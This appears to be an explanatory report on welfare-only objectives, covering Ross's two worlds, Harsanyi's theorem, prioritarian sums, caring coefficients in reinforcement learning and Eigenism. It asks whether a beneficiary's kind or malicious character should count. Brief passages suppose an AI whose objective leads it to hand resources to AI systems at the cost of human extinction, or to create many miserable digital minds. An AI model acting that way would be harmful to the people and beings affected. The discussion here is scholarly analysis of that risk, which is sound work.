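# Welfare-only objectives and the character of those they benefit

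## What it means to count only welfare

A welfare-only objective is a function that ranks outcomes only by how well the beings in them fare. The best-known example is the total of everyone's happiness, which Jeremy Bentham and the other classical utilitarians wanted laws and actions to maximise. Welfare economists use functions of this kind to compare policies, and some artificial intelligence researchers have written them down as goals for machines. Under these objectives, relief for a cruel person counts as much as the same relief for a kind one, unless their difference in character later affects somebody's welfare. Many people find this hard to accept. An older tradition took the opposite view. Leibniz wrote in 1697 that everyone should have happiness in proportion to their virtue.

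### Ann, Ben and one dose of medicine

Suppose Ann and Ben have the same painful illness, and there is only one dose of medicine. Ann is kind. She is glad when other people do well and goes to some trouble to help them. Ben is malicious. He enjoys other people's misfortunes and would cause more of them if he could do so safely. On a scale where each now has a welfare of 0, the dose would raise whoever gets it to 10. The choice affects nobody else, now or later.

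Total welfare is 10 + 0 = 10 if Ann gets the dose and 0 + 10 = 10 if Ben gets it, so an objective that counts only total welfare ranks the two outcomes equally.

A tie-break in Ann's favour would not solve the problem, because it would help her only when the two benefits are exactly equal, which in practice they almost never are. If the medicine works slightly better on Ben and would raise him to 10.1, the total is higher if he gets it, and Ann's kindness does not change that.

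In this case, nobody else is affected. This condition matters because a real Ben might use his recovered strength to hurt someone, and a welfare-only objective can count that harm like any other. Excluding such effects lets us ask whether Ben's character matters apart from them.

### Welfare

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a being's life goes for that being. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) defines it as what is good for someone in itself rather than as a means to something else, so money is not part of welfare, however useful it may be. "Good for" differs from "morally good". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a gift to charity, which may be morally good and good for the people who receive it, but may or may not be good for the giver. So Ann can be a far better person than Ben and have the same welfare.

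Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, following Derek Parfit's 1984 classification. Hedonism holds that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. In Bentham's version, the value of a pleasure depends mainly on its intensity and duration. Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, make a life better, and not only because they bring pleasure or satisfy desires.

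Hedonism and desire theories give different verdicts in ordinary cases. Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, imagines a man who wants his co-workers' respect and happily believes he has it, while they ridicule him behind his back. For a hedonist, the ridicule does him no harm, since it never affects how he feels. A desire theorist can say that it makes his life worse. Hurka also recalls that Freud, at the end of his life, refused painkillers to keep a clear mind. Hedonism implies that this was a mistake if it left Freud with less pleasure overall, whereas on a desire theory it may have been best for him.

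The choice of welfare theory matters less for Ann and Ben than one might expect. Hedonists count the end of the pain, and desire theorists count the satisfaction of both patients' desire for it to end (assuming that neither would refuse painkillers to keep a clear head, as Freud did). An objective list theory complicates the example if the list includes moral virtue, as it does for those who follow Aristotle in thinking that exercising virtue is good for the virtuous person. Ben's malice then lowers his own welfare, so if he and Ann both stand at 0, he must have more of some other good, or less pain. This makes the example harder to set up, but if both do stand at 0 and the dose is worth 10 to each, the totals are still equal. To avoid this result, a theory of welfare would have to imply that the same relief is worth less to Ben because of his character, which is a much stronger claim than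 that virtue belongs on the list.

### Functions and weights

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that rank higher. Economists often use the term for one person's preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they adopted this use because pleasure and pain are hard to measure and even harder to compare between people, while choices can be observed. The term also covers a function that an impartial planner might use to rank whole outcomes, including everyone in them. These two uses are easy to confuse. Ann's utility function might give a high number to Ben's recovery because she is kind and wants him to be well, but we can't infer from her preferences how a planner should rank the outcomes in which he does and doesn't recover. In this report, "objective" always means the function that ranks whole outcomes.

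A reward function does a similar job in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error. It assigns a number to what happens at each step, and training adjusts the program to collect more reward over time. A designer who sets the reward equal to the sum of everyone's welfare has written a welfare-only objective.

A welfare weight is the number by which one being's welfare is multiplied before it goes into the total. For Ann and Ben:

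V = (Ann's weight × Ann's welfare) + (Ben's weight × Ben's welfare)

With both weights at 1, V is 10 whoever gets the dose. With Ann's weight at 2 and Ben's at 1, V is 20 if she gets it and 10 if he does, and the indifference has gone. What matters is where the 2 comes from. Some philosophers give more weight to gains for people who are worse off. That rule needs no information except welfare levels, so the objective is still welfare-only, and since Ann and Ben both start at 0 it cannot separate them. If Ann has the larger weight because she is kind, the function needs a fact about her that her welfare level does not contain, and it has stopped being welfare-only. (Nor can it simply favour Ann by name. The formal proof of indifference, which comes later, makes that requirement explicit.)

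The philosophy behind such objectives is welfarism, the view that the goodness of an outcome depends only on individual welfare. This view is hard to reconcile with the belief that wrongdoers should suffer simply because they deserve to, since such punishment may harm one person and benefit nobody. But a person can adopt a welfare-only objective without being a welfarist. For example, a hospital's managers might ignore patients' characters because doctors are bad judges of character, or because patients would stop trusting doctors who tried to judge it, and still believe that good people deserve to do better.

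### Character, desert and intention

Three things could distinguish Ann from Ben apart from their welfare.

Character is a being's lasting dispositions toward others, from benevolent to malicious. This is close to Aristotle's account of virtue as a habitual disposition to act in certain ways. G. E. Moore largely accepts that account in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). Ben's character includes what he enjoys and what he would do given the chance, so he can be malicious even in a week when he harms nobody.

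Desert is what a being merits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* divides a typical claim of desert into a deserver, a thing deserved, and a "desert base", the feature that makes the person deserve it. It also separates desert from entitlement, which depends on an institution's rules. If a grandfather leaves everything to a rich and vicious grandchild who never respected him, and nothing to a poor and caring one, the law entitles the vicious grandchild to the money, but we may still say that the caring one deserved it more.

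In ordinary speech, a desert base need not be anything good or bad about the person. A child with a painful illness deserves care, and diners who fall ill from spoiled food deserve compensation. Ben is ill, so in this broad sense he deserves the medicine as much as Ann does. The dispute about welfare-only objectives concerns a narrower kind of desert, in which people deserve a level of welfare because of their conduct or character.

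Intention is what an agent aimed at in acting, as distinct from what resulted. It can differ from character, since a kind person may do one spiteful thing and Ben may sincerely help a stranger. Its relation to desert is complicated. Hurka (2014), in *Desert*, describes two people who both intend murder. Bystanders restrain one, but the other goes ahead. They may be equally vicious, yet only the one who acts deserves punishment for a criminal act. Malice that someone merely feels, with no intention to act on it, merits no legal punishment. Moral desert, as Hurka describes it, usually depends instead on the virtue or vice in a person's whole life. So whether Ben "deserves less" depends partly on which kind of desert is in question. If he has never acted on his malice, he could still deserve less morally even though he deserves no legal punishment.

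### Ross's two worlds

The standard argument that welfare alone is not enough comes from W. D. Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930). Ross compared two worlds with the same total amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one, the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable; in the other, the reverse is true. He thought hardly anyone would hesitate to call the first world better. The amounts of pleasure and virtue cannot explain why, because they are the same in both worlds. The worlds differ in who has the pleasure. Ross concluded that the allocation of pleasure to the virtuous is good in its own right, and he listed it as an intrinsic good alongside virtue, knowledge and pleasure.

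The choice between Ann and Ben has the same structure on a small scale. The world contains one kind person, one malicious person and ten units of relief, whoever gets the dose.

Ross makes another comparison in the same book that is easily confused with this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* describes two worlds with equal pleasure in each, one of virtuous people and one of vicious people, and reports that Ross judges the virtuous world better. That comparison is about whether virtue has value of its own. Someone could agree that it does and still be indifferent between giving the dose to Ann and giving it to Ben, because giving it to Ben does not make Ann any less kind. Preferring Ann requires the further claim that it matters whether happiness and virtue go together in the same life.

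Bentham and Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, both died before Ross wrote, but their theory implies most of a reply. If pleasure is the only good, and the two worlds contain equal amounts of pleasure and pain, the worlds are equally good. The utilitarian must then explain why nearly everyone thinks otherwise, and an obvious explanation is that rewarding the virtuous is useful in real life. Sidgwick describes a "utilitarian interpretation of Desert", in which saying that a man deserves a reward for a service means that rewarding him is expedient, because it encourages him and others to do similar things again. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that Sidgwick meant to endorse this account.) The utilitarian can say that we have all learned to want good people to prosper, and that we still want it when we imagine a world without the usual benefits.

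This reply is a poor account of what people mean by desert. The same encyclopedia entry gives the case of a popular man who is guilty of something that nobody believes he did. Punishing him would cause an outcry and do no good, but he still deserves it. The utilitarian also cannot object that the world with happy virtuous people would surely produce more pleasure in the long run, if the totals cover the whole history of each world. The hedonist makes that objection to Ross's other comparison, and Ross answers that disease might cancel out the extra pleasure that virtuous people bring about. The hedonist can reply that virtuous people would be more likely to find a cure, but totals for the whole history would already include the effects of that cure.

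The reply is stronger as a doubt about the evidence, because a preference formed where rewarding virtue has good effects may not be a reliable guide to cases where, by stipulation, it has none. Bentham and Sidgwick were also willing to revise common-sense morality, so showing that they disagree with it does not refute them. Ross, by contrast, treated the considered convictions of ordinary people as the data that a moral theory has to fit. Much of the dispute is about this difference in method, which comparing the two worlds does not settle.

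Even if Ross is right about which world is better, his comparison doesn't show why, because the worlds differ in both the happiness of the virtuous and the misery of the vicious. A reader may prefer the world where the virtuous are happy and the vicious are miserable because Ann's happiness is worth more, because Ben's misery is good, or for both reasons. Someone who would give Ann the last dose might still be horrified at the idea of withholding a spare one from Ben.

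### Three questions to keep apart

Discussions of whether "bad people's happiness" counts tend to mix up three questions.

One question is whether a bad person's innocent pleasure counts in full. Pleasure is innocent here if it involves no harm to anyone, as with Ben's relief from pain or his enjoyment of a hot bath. Bentham would count both at full value. Hurka mentions the opposite extreme in *Value Theory*, the view that pleasure is good only when a morally virtuous person has it. Many of the views in between are desert-adjusted theories, which let the value of a person's welfare depend on how much welfare that person deserves.

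Whether pleasure in another being's harm counts at all is a separate question. Hurka's example is a torturer who enjoys the victim's pain. Hedonism implies that this enjoyment makes the situation better than if the torturer felt nothing, and better still than if the torturer were distressed by the pain. That ranking seems backwards. The objection concerns what the pleasure is about and need not involve the person's general character, since even Ann might gloat over a rival's humiliation on a bad day. It is therefore consistent to count Ben's enjoyment of his bath in full and give no credit for gloating, whether his or Ann's.

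Ross's use of "innocent" blurs this distinction. He excludes pleasure taken in cruelty or in the misfortunes of others, but also pleasure that the person does not deserve, so Ben's relief might not count as innocent merely because it is Ben's. Here, "innocent" describes only what the pleasure is taken in, not whether the person deserves it.

A welfare-only objective also leaves out the helper's motive. Ann's welfare is the same whether a doctor gives her a treatment out of pity or for the fee. Ross himself kept motives out of duty. He listed a duty of "beneficence" rather than "benevolence" because he thought we have a duty to do certain things, but no duty to do them from certain motives. How much credit the doctor deserves is still an ethical question, but critics fault a welfare-only objective for ignoring facts about the person who receives the help, not about the person who gives it.

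Motives and intentions are relevant here when they change what others owe someone. Suppose Ann caught her illness from Ben. If he infected her by accident, their claims to the dose may well be equal, but if he did it on purpose, most people would say he has lost some of his claim, even though both patients are in as much pain as they would be if it had been an accident.

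## How a welfare-only objective is written down

Anyone who writes down a welfare-only objective has to decide whose welfare to include, how to measure it, what weight to give each being, how to combine the results and what period of time to cover. Most of the objectives below fit one pattern:

V = a₁·f(w₁) + a₂·f(w₂) + … + aₙ·f(wₙ)

Being i, one of n beings, has welfare wᵢ and welfare weight aᵢ. The function f can give extra value to gains for beings with little welfare. Bentham's total sets every weight to 1 and lets f return welfare unchanged. No symbol stands for character, so a designer who wanted kindness to count would have to build it into the weights or the measure of welfare.

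### Who counts

Designers have to decide whose interests an AI system should consult. The system can't decide this by consulting everyone, because it would already need to know who "everyone" is. The debate about coherent extrapolated volition shows how much depends on this decision. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, proposed in 2004 that a superintelligent AI should do what humans would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and that it should act on the wishes that converge.

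The standard version consults only humans who are alive now. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, compares this with an AI that consults only men, or only the chief executive of the company that built it. Anyone left out would matter only as much as those consulted cared about them. Moret would include every sentient being, present and future, and would count anything with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. The AI would build a detailed model of each mind, give the model more knowledge and more time to think, and act on the coherent preferences that resulted. This process would change the model of a squirrel, for example, but not the squirrel itself, and nobody can now predict what preferences that model would end up with.

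Future beings make the rule harder to state. If the AI had to satisfy all the beings who would exist after it acted, it could create enormous numbers of digital minds with very simple wishes, satisfy those wishes, and neglect everyone else. Moret's rule counts only the beings who exist when the AI makes each decision, and adds new ones once they exist. The wishes of existing beings then determine which new minds the AI creates.

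Some of the beings in the group want to harm others. Moret counts predators' violent preferences along with the rest and expects the victims' desire not to suffer to outweigh them. Moret's rule does not guarantee this, because the result depends on how many beings are on each side and how strong their desires are. A plain total also counts Ben's enjoyment of other people's misfortunes. The economist John Harsanyi preferred to exclude antisocial preferences altogether.

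Extrapolated volition is a welfare-only objective only if welfare consists in getting what one would want on reflection, and perhaps not even then. If people still wanted the cruel to fare worse than the kind after long reflection, an AI that followed their wishes would take character into account. Moret also leaves open whether anyone should try to build such a system. An AI that valued digital minds but misread their suffering might create vast numbers of miserable ones, and a campaign to include animals might provoke a backlash that left them worse off.

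### Putting welfare on one scale

Adding Ann's welfare to Ben's requires measuring both in the same unit. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) reviews several ways to do this and points out that most rely on a substantial assumption.

Health economists score illnesses with a "time trade-off". If four years with Ann's illness are as good for her as one year in good health, a year with the illness scores 1/4. This method assumes that the welfare of a life is the sum of the welfare of its years, so extra years can't matter less to someone who has already had many. A "person trade-off" is based instead on how many people in one state would balance one person in a better state. It can't be used to argue for adding up welfare, because it assumes that adding is correct.

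Hedonists can instead count the smallest steps in pleasure that a person can notice. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng uses such steps to defend comparisons between people, which many modern economists reject. The method treats one noticeable step as the same amount of welfare in everybody. A more sensitive person therefore gains more from the same rise in income.

Lotteries give a fourth measure. Suppose a mild drug is exactly as good for Ann as a 60% chance of a full cure and a 40% chance of no relief. On a scale where no relief is 0 and a full cure is 1, the mild drug scores 0.6. Ben's scale also runs from 0 to 1, but only because we chose those numbers. His full cure might be worth twice as much to him as Ann's is to her, and we couldn't learn this from any choices they make between lotteries for themselves.

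### Totals, averages and priority

Once the numbers are on one scale, the three best-known rules for combining them are:

Total = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Average = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

Prioritarian = f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ), where f rises more and more slowly

For prioritarians, who favour the worse off, the square root is a simple example of a suitable f, although it does not work for negative welfare. Here is how the rules compare two policies that affect Ann, Ben and a third person, Cara:

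| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Total | Average | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 16 | 1 | 1 | 18 | 6 | 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 |
| Policy B | 9 | 4 | 4 | 17 | 5.67 | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 |

Policy A has the higher total and average welfare, while policy B has the higher prioritarian sum. Ann loses 7 units of welfare in moving from A to B, but the square root of her welfare falls only from 4 to 3. Ben and Cara gain just 3 units each, and the square root of each person's welfare rises from 1 to 2. If Ann and Ben swapped places under either policy, every score would stay the same.

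The total and the average always rank two outcomes the same way when the same number of people exist in both. They can rank them differently when the number changes. Suppose policy A also led to the birth of a fourth person, Dev, with a welfare of 2. The total would rise from 18 to 20, but the average would fall from 6 to 5. An average objective would rate Dev's birth as a change for the worse, even though Dev has a life worth living and nobody else loses anything.

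### Over what time

In reinforcement learning, designers usually multiply a future reward by a discount factor, γ (gamma), once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a benefit of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. Discounting often makes the mathematics easier, but in a welfare objective it also makes the same pain matter less if it comes later. Moret notes that many philosophers think distance in time alone cannot make someone's interests less important.

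Prioritarians also have to say when a person counts as worse off. Suppose Ann has a welfare of 16 this year and will have 0 next year, while Ben has 4 in both years. Ben is worse off over the two years, with 8 to Ann's 16, but Ann will be worse off next year. If a doctor has one dose to give next year, a prioritarian who looks at both years together would give it to Ben, and one who looks at each year separately would give it to Ann. The total objective avoids this problem because it gives the same answer whether we add up years first or people first.

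### Harsanyi's theorem

Bentham and Sidgwick largely took it for granted that the good of a group is the sum of its members' good. Harsanyi argued for this from two premises in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955).

The first premise is that both what is good for each person and what is good overall follow expected utility theory. In that theory, the value of a lottery is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The theory rests on four axioms. Rankings must cover every pair of options and must be transitive. Adding the same chance of some third thing to two options must not reverse their order. If one option lies between two others, some gamble on the outer two must be as good as the middle one.

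The other premise is a Pareto principle for lotteries. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the result with two people and some fruit. The same steps work for Ann, Ben and their medicine:

1. Give each person a scale on which no relief is 0 and a full cure is 1. Call the mild drug's score a for Ann and b for Ben. As before, a is 0.6. Let b be 0.8.
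2. Make a social scale on which curing both is 1 and curing neither is 0. Call the value of curing only Ann p, the value of curing only Ben q, and the value of giving both of them the mild drug x. The aim is to find x.
3. Compare two coin tosses. In the "together" toss, heads gives both patients the mild drug and tails gives them nothing. In the "apart" toss, heads gives the drug to Ann alone and tails gives it to Ben alone. Either way, each patient has a 50% chance of the drug. The tosses are equally good for Ann and equally good for Ben, so by the Pareto principle they are equally good overall.
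4. The "together" toss is worth x/2. To value the "apart" toss, note that the mild drug is as good for Ann as a chance a of a full cure, and that Ben gets nothing in either case. Giving it to her alone is therefore worth a × p. By the same reasoning, giving it to Ben alone is worth b × q. The toss is worth half of ap + bq.
5. Since the tosses are equally good, x = ap + bq.

The social value x of treating both patients is a weighted sum of their utilities, pa + qb. If both are fully cured, a, b and x are all 1, so the weights p and q must add up to 1. With equal weights of 0.5, giving both patients the mild drug is worth 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.

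Some philosophers reject the third step. The "together" toss gives the drug to both patients or neither, while the "apart" toss always gives it to only one. Someone who cares about equality might therefore prefer the "together" toss, even though neither patient has any reason to. They would have to give up the Pareto principle for lotteries, but they could keep it for certain outcomes.

The economist Amartya Sen made a different objection, that the utilities in the theorem need not be amounts of welfare. If each person's utility is the square root of their welfare, adding up utilities gives the prioritarian objective, and two people with welfare of 5 each have a higher total than one with 10 and one with 0. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree that the theorem alone does not establish utilitarianism, but it does establish a link between risk and inequality. If it is bad for a person to gamble a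 moderate level of welfare on double or nothing, it is also bad, other things being equal, to double one person's moderate welfare by reducing another's to nothing.

The most important point for Ann and Ben is that Harsanyi's premises require only that p and q be positive and add up to 1. A planner could set p at 0.7 because Ann is kind and q at 0.3 because Ben is malicious, and still satisfy every premise, at least if their characters are the same in all the outcomes being compared. Giving both of them the mild drug would then be worth 0.42 + 0.24 = 0.66.

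Harsanyi knew that his postulates did not fix the weights. In a note in the 1955 paper, he discusses a related set of postulates that also lead to a sum, and allows that other considerations may influence the relative weights. He adds that further postulates could prevent this only as far as people can compare utilities objectively, without relying on their own value judgments. In another note, he says that ruling out negative weights also takes an extra postulate. The original theorem assumed only that outcomes are equally good overall when they are equally good for everyone. This allows a negative weight for Ben, which would make his recovery a change for the worse.

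Equal weights therefore need a separate argument. One appeals to anonymity, the requirement that swapping who has which welfare level leaves an outcome's value unchanged. Another is Harsanyi's, which Weymark (2013) calls the impartial observer theorem in *Harsanyi, John C. (1920–2000)*. An observer chooses between societies as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in them, with that person's tastes and circumstances. A rational observer would pick the society with the highest average utility. The weights are equal because the observer is as likely to be Ben as Ann. Someone who thinks that character matters could accept Harsanyi's mathematics and ask why the chances should be equal.

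### Caring coefficients

Researchers in reinforcement learning have written down weighted sums of the same kind. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, wanted to stop agents from causing harm that their designers had forgotten to mention, such as a robot that breaks a vase because the vase is in its way. They added other agents' expected future rewards to the learning agent's own reward, each multiplied by a number that they call a caring coefficient. The reward at each step is:

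Before the final step: α₁·r₁

At the final step: α₁·r₁ + γ · Σᵢ αᵢ · Σⱼ P(Vᵢⱼ) · Vᵢⱼ(s′)

Here r₁ is the learning agent's own reward for the step, α₁ is the coefficient on that reward, and s′ is the state of the world when the agent finishes. A value function gives the total reward an agent can expect from a given state onwards. The designer may not know agent i's value function, so the formula uses several candidates, Vᵢ₁, Vᵢ₂ and so on, each with a probability P. If one candidate, with probability 0.7, gives agent 2 a value of −20 at s′, and another, with probability 0.3, gives −30, the formula multiplies the weighted average, −23, by α₂.

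The experiments took place in small grid worlds. In one, two agents each had to build a box, and both needed the only key to the factory. The second agent followed a fixed routine while the first one learned. With the second agent's coefficient at 0, the first agent left with the key, and the two scored −24 and −123. Returning the key would have lowered the first agent's score by 1 point and raised the second's by 90. Once the coefficient passed 1/90, or about 0.011, the first agent's best policy was to return the key, and the scores became −25 and −33. Above a coefficient of 1, the first agent waited and let the other use the key first. The scores then reversed to −33 and −25, with the total still at −58.

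In a version where the agents took turns, more caring eventually reduced the total. The first agent began to carry extra wood and a hammer to the factory for the second, which took at least as much work as it saved.

Another example had three agents with different coefficients. Agent 2 owned a garden on the shortest path to the exit and lost 20 points whenever anyone walked through it. The learning agent crossed the garden when agent 2's coefficient was 0 and walked around it when the coefficient was 1. At 10, it gave up 50 points to build a fence, which forced agent 3 to take the longer route as well. The damage from agent 3's walk counted as 20 points at a coefficient of 1, which was too little to justify the fence, but as 200 at a coefficient of 10.

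In the fence example, a coefficient of 1 would have produced the same behaviour if the designer had recorded the damage to the garden as 200 points instead of 20. So we can't tell from the agent's behaviour whether it gives agent 2 ten times the weight or uses a scale on which agent 2's losses are ten times as large. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, and suggest that a designer might use the coefficients to correct for this. Each coefficient would then combine a factual correction for scale with a moral judgement about how much weight to give that agent. Harsanyi's weights have the same ambiguity.

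The method also requires a lot of prior knowledge. The designer needs a probability distribution over the other agents' value functions or, when all the agents act at once, over their reward functions. The researchers supplied this information themselves and did not try to show how anyone could obtain it realistically. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, avoid the problem by having an agent estimate what reward it would get in the other's place. This works only to the extent that others want the same things as the agent.

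A designer could use caring coefficients to reward good character by giving a higher coefficient to agents who return the key, but the researchers did not do this in any of these experiments. They chose the coefficients by hand, and they warn that someone could also choose them to harm others.

### Weighting by connectedness

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has proposed a general rule for setting the weights. In *Eigenism* (2026), Hendrycks suggests that an agent should maximise

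S = c₁·w₁ + c₂·w₂ + … + cₙ·wₙ

where cᵢ is being i's connectedness to the agent. If connectedness is 1 for the agent and 0 for everybody else, the formula describes an egoist. If it is 1 for every sentient being, it describes a utilitarian. Hendrycks wants something in between.

Connectedness measures how much of the agent's identity, such as its memories, relationships and values, another being carries. Beings who carry the same piece of information split the credit for it. Suppose half of your identity is known only to you, and you share the other half with one friend. Your connectedness is then 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 to yourself and 0.25 to your friend. For a typical person, Hendrycks gives illustrative estimates of 0.577 for the self, 0.093 for a spouse, 0.020 for a best friend and about 0.0000000000006 for a stranger in another country.

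Eigenism is not strictly a welfare-only objective, because connectedness is not a fact about anyone's welfare. Connectedness doesn't measure character either, since a spiteful brother who shared your childhood would get far more weight than a kind stranger. Shared values raise connectedness whatever those values are, so a malicious agent would have some extra reason to care about others who share its malice. Hendrycks suggests that eigenists would not waste resources on free riders or enemies, but the formula has no term for hostility, and an enemy with whom you have a long history might score quite highly.

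AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (September 2026) attacks the equal weighting of all sentient beings, which it claims is popular among people who build advanced AI, and recommends Eigenism instead. The essay argues that if AI systems could turn resources into happiness more efficiently than humans can, a total objective might favour giving them nearly everything, even if humans went extinct as a result. This argument is sound, given its assumptions about AI happiness, but the evidence about the companies is weaker. Much of it consists of personal ties between staff and the effective altruism movement, and the essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction.

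Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian philosopher, thinks that Eigenism is much worse than the view it is meant to replace. In *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, he argues that similarity has no moral importance in itself. If two people differ only in that one shares your favourite colour, it would be absurd to care more about that person's suffering. Dividing concern among copies also has strange effects. If many identical copies of a person are already being tortured, creating 100,000 more would hardly matter, since the new copies would mostly take a share of the concern already given to the existing ones.

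Adelstein also objects to the numbers. Hendrycks's estimates imply that you should give yourself about 900 billion times the weight of a foreign stranger (Adelstein puts it at 360 billion), so one meal for you could matter more than feeding everyone in India. Hendrycks points out that strangers' weights add up when a policy affects millions of people at once. But on the same estimates, the combined weight of all 7.8 billion foreign strangers is about 0.005, less than a hundredth of the weight you give yourself. Better estimates might make this result less extreme, but the objection about similarity would remain, because it applies however small the extra weight is.

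Connectedness would not help a doctor choose between Ann and Ben either. If both are strangers to the doctor, their weights are tiny and almost equal, and any difference would depend on what each happens to share with the doctor.

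## Why the character of beneficiaries drops out

Harsanyi's premises would let a planner give Ann a larger weight than Ben, so they cannot explain why the usual welfare-only objectives are indifferent between the two patients. Two other assumptions explain it. Anonymity, the requirement about swapping welfare levels, rules out a permanently lower weight for Ben. Pareto indifference requires two outcomes to rank equally when everyone fares equally well in both. It allows a lower weight for Ben but rules out credit or blame for conduct that affects nobody's welfare.

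### Swapping welfare levels

We can write each outcome as a pair of numbers, with Ann's welfare first. Treating Ann leads to (10, 0), and treating Ben leads to (0, 10). An objective that depends only on welfare can use only these numbers, so it assigns the outcomes the values V(10, 0) and V(0, 10). Swapping the two welfare levels turns one pair into the other, so anonymity makes the values equal, and the objective is indifferent between treating Ann and treating Ben.

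The proof doesn't depend on adding up the numbers, so it also applies to the average, the prioritarian sum and an objective based only on the welfare of whoever is worst off. The last two can still favour one patient when the starting points differ. If Ann starts at 3 and Ben at 0, treating her leads to (13, 0) and treating him leads to (3, 10). The totals are equal, but a prioritarian would treat Ben because he is worse off. If the starting points were reversed, the same prioritarian would treat Ann. The choice depends on who starts worse off, regardless of which of them is kind.

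Suppose a designer gives Ann a weight of 1 and Ben a weight of 0.5. Treating Ann scores 10 and treating Ben scores 5, so the objective ranks treating Ann higher. It violates anonymity, because swapping the two welfare levels changes the score. It still satisfies Pareto indifference, because two outcomes get the same score whenever Ann's welfare is the same in both and so is Ben's. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2004), in *Multi-Profile Welfarism*, give a similar example, in which person 1 has a weight of 2 and everybody else a weight of 1, perhaps because person 1 is hardworking in every outcome. They count this objective as welfarist but not impartial.

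The designer may have chosen the weights because Ann is kind, but the finished formula contains only the numbers 1 and 0.5. As long as Ann is kind and Ben malicious in every outcome being compared, the rankings would be the same if the designer had chosen those weights for an unrelated reason, such as a preference for people called Ann.

### Conduct that changes nobody's welfare

Suppose Ben puts poison in Ann's tea. She knocks the cup over before drinking any and never learns what was in it, and Ben feels neither regret nor disappointment. Now suppose instead that he makes her ordinary tea, she knocks that over, and everything else is the same. Ann is equally well off in both cases, and so is Ben, so Pareto indifference requires the two cases to rank equally.

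An objective that subtracted 5 from the total for each attempted poisoning would break this requirement, but it would satisfy anonymity because the deduction stays the same when Ann and Ben swap welfare levels. It would also rank both uses of the dose equally. If Ben tried to poison Ann last year, that attempt is part of the history of both outcomes and lowers both scores by 5.

In 1979, Sen attacked Pareto indifference with a more disturbing example, which *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) retells. It compares three states of a two-person society, with welfare levels chosen here for illustration. In state x, person 1 has a welfare of 4 and person 2, who is richer, has 10. In state y, an egalitarian government has moved some of person 2's wealth to person 1, and their welfare levels are 7 and 8. In state z, the government instead allows person 1, a sadist, to torture person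 2. Person 1 enjoys it, and the levels are again 7 and 8.

A total objective ranks both y and z above x, and any welfare-only objective ranks y and z equally. Sen concluded that anyone who sees a moral difference between the tax and the torture must reject welfarism. Giving the sadist a lower weight still leaves y and z tied. With a weight of 0.5 for person 1, both score 3.5 + 8 = 11.5. The example also doesn't depend on person 1's lasting character, since it would still work if person 1 were normally kind and tortured someone only once.

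In *Welfarism*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1981) defends welfarism against this attack. He treats the ban on torture as a rule derived from its long-run effects on welfare, rather than as a basic value. Like the utilitarian reply to Ross, this gives a good reason to support the ban in real life, but a welfarist still has to rank the two states equally if the 7s and 8s already include every later effect.

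### Swapping character as well as welfare

Under the usual anonymity condition, exchanging Ann's and Ben's welfare levels changes nothing of importance, even if Ann stays kind and Ben stays malicious. This is hard to accept for anyone who thinks that kindness matters. Blackorby and colleagues accept that the usual condition is unconvincing for this reason, and replace it with one in which people's personal characteristics are swapped along with their welfare. Matthew Adler, a legal scholar, uses a similar condition for welfare and desert. This version of anonymity rules out special treatment for Ann merely because she is Ann.

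The new condition permits an objective to weight people's welfare by their character. Suppose an objective gives a weight of 1 to kind people and 0.5 to malicious people, whoever they are. If Ann is kind and has a welfare of 10, while Ben is malicious and has a welfare of 0, the score is 10. If Ann and Ben swap both character and welfare, the score is still 10.

Pareto indifference removes these weights again, as three outcomes are enough to show:

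| | Ann | Ben | Score with character weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | kind, welfare 10 | malicious, welfare 0 | 10 |
| Outcome 2 | kind, welfare 0 | malicious, welfare 10 | 5 |
| Outcome 3 | malicious, welfare 0 | kind, welfare 10 | 10 |

Outcome 3 is outcome 1 with Ann's and Ben's welfare and character both swapped, so the two outcomes rank equally under the new anonymity condition. Ann has 0 and Ben has 10 in both outcome 2 and outcome 3, so those rank equally under Pareto indifference. Outcomes 1 and 2 therefore rank equally, so treating kind Ann is no better or worse than treating malicious Ben.

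The proof needs outcome 3, in which Ann and Ben have each other's characters, but a doctor with one dose of medicine cannot bring that about. If the doctor compares only outcomes 1 and 2, Pareto indifference does not apply, because each patient fares better in one than in the other. In *Justice, Claims and Prioritarianism*, Adler (2016) shows that priority for more deserving people is consistent with the Pareto principles whenever each person's level of desert is the same across the options. A hospital could therefore use character weights to hand out medicine without contradicting itself.

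Character weights cause difficulty when a choice affects people's character, such as how to run schools or prisons. Outcomes like 2 and 3 can then both be possible, and the weights will rank one above the other although nobody is better or worse off. The hospital could drop its weights for these choices only, but it would need a reason why kindness matters in one setting and not the other.

Here is how four objectives compare:

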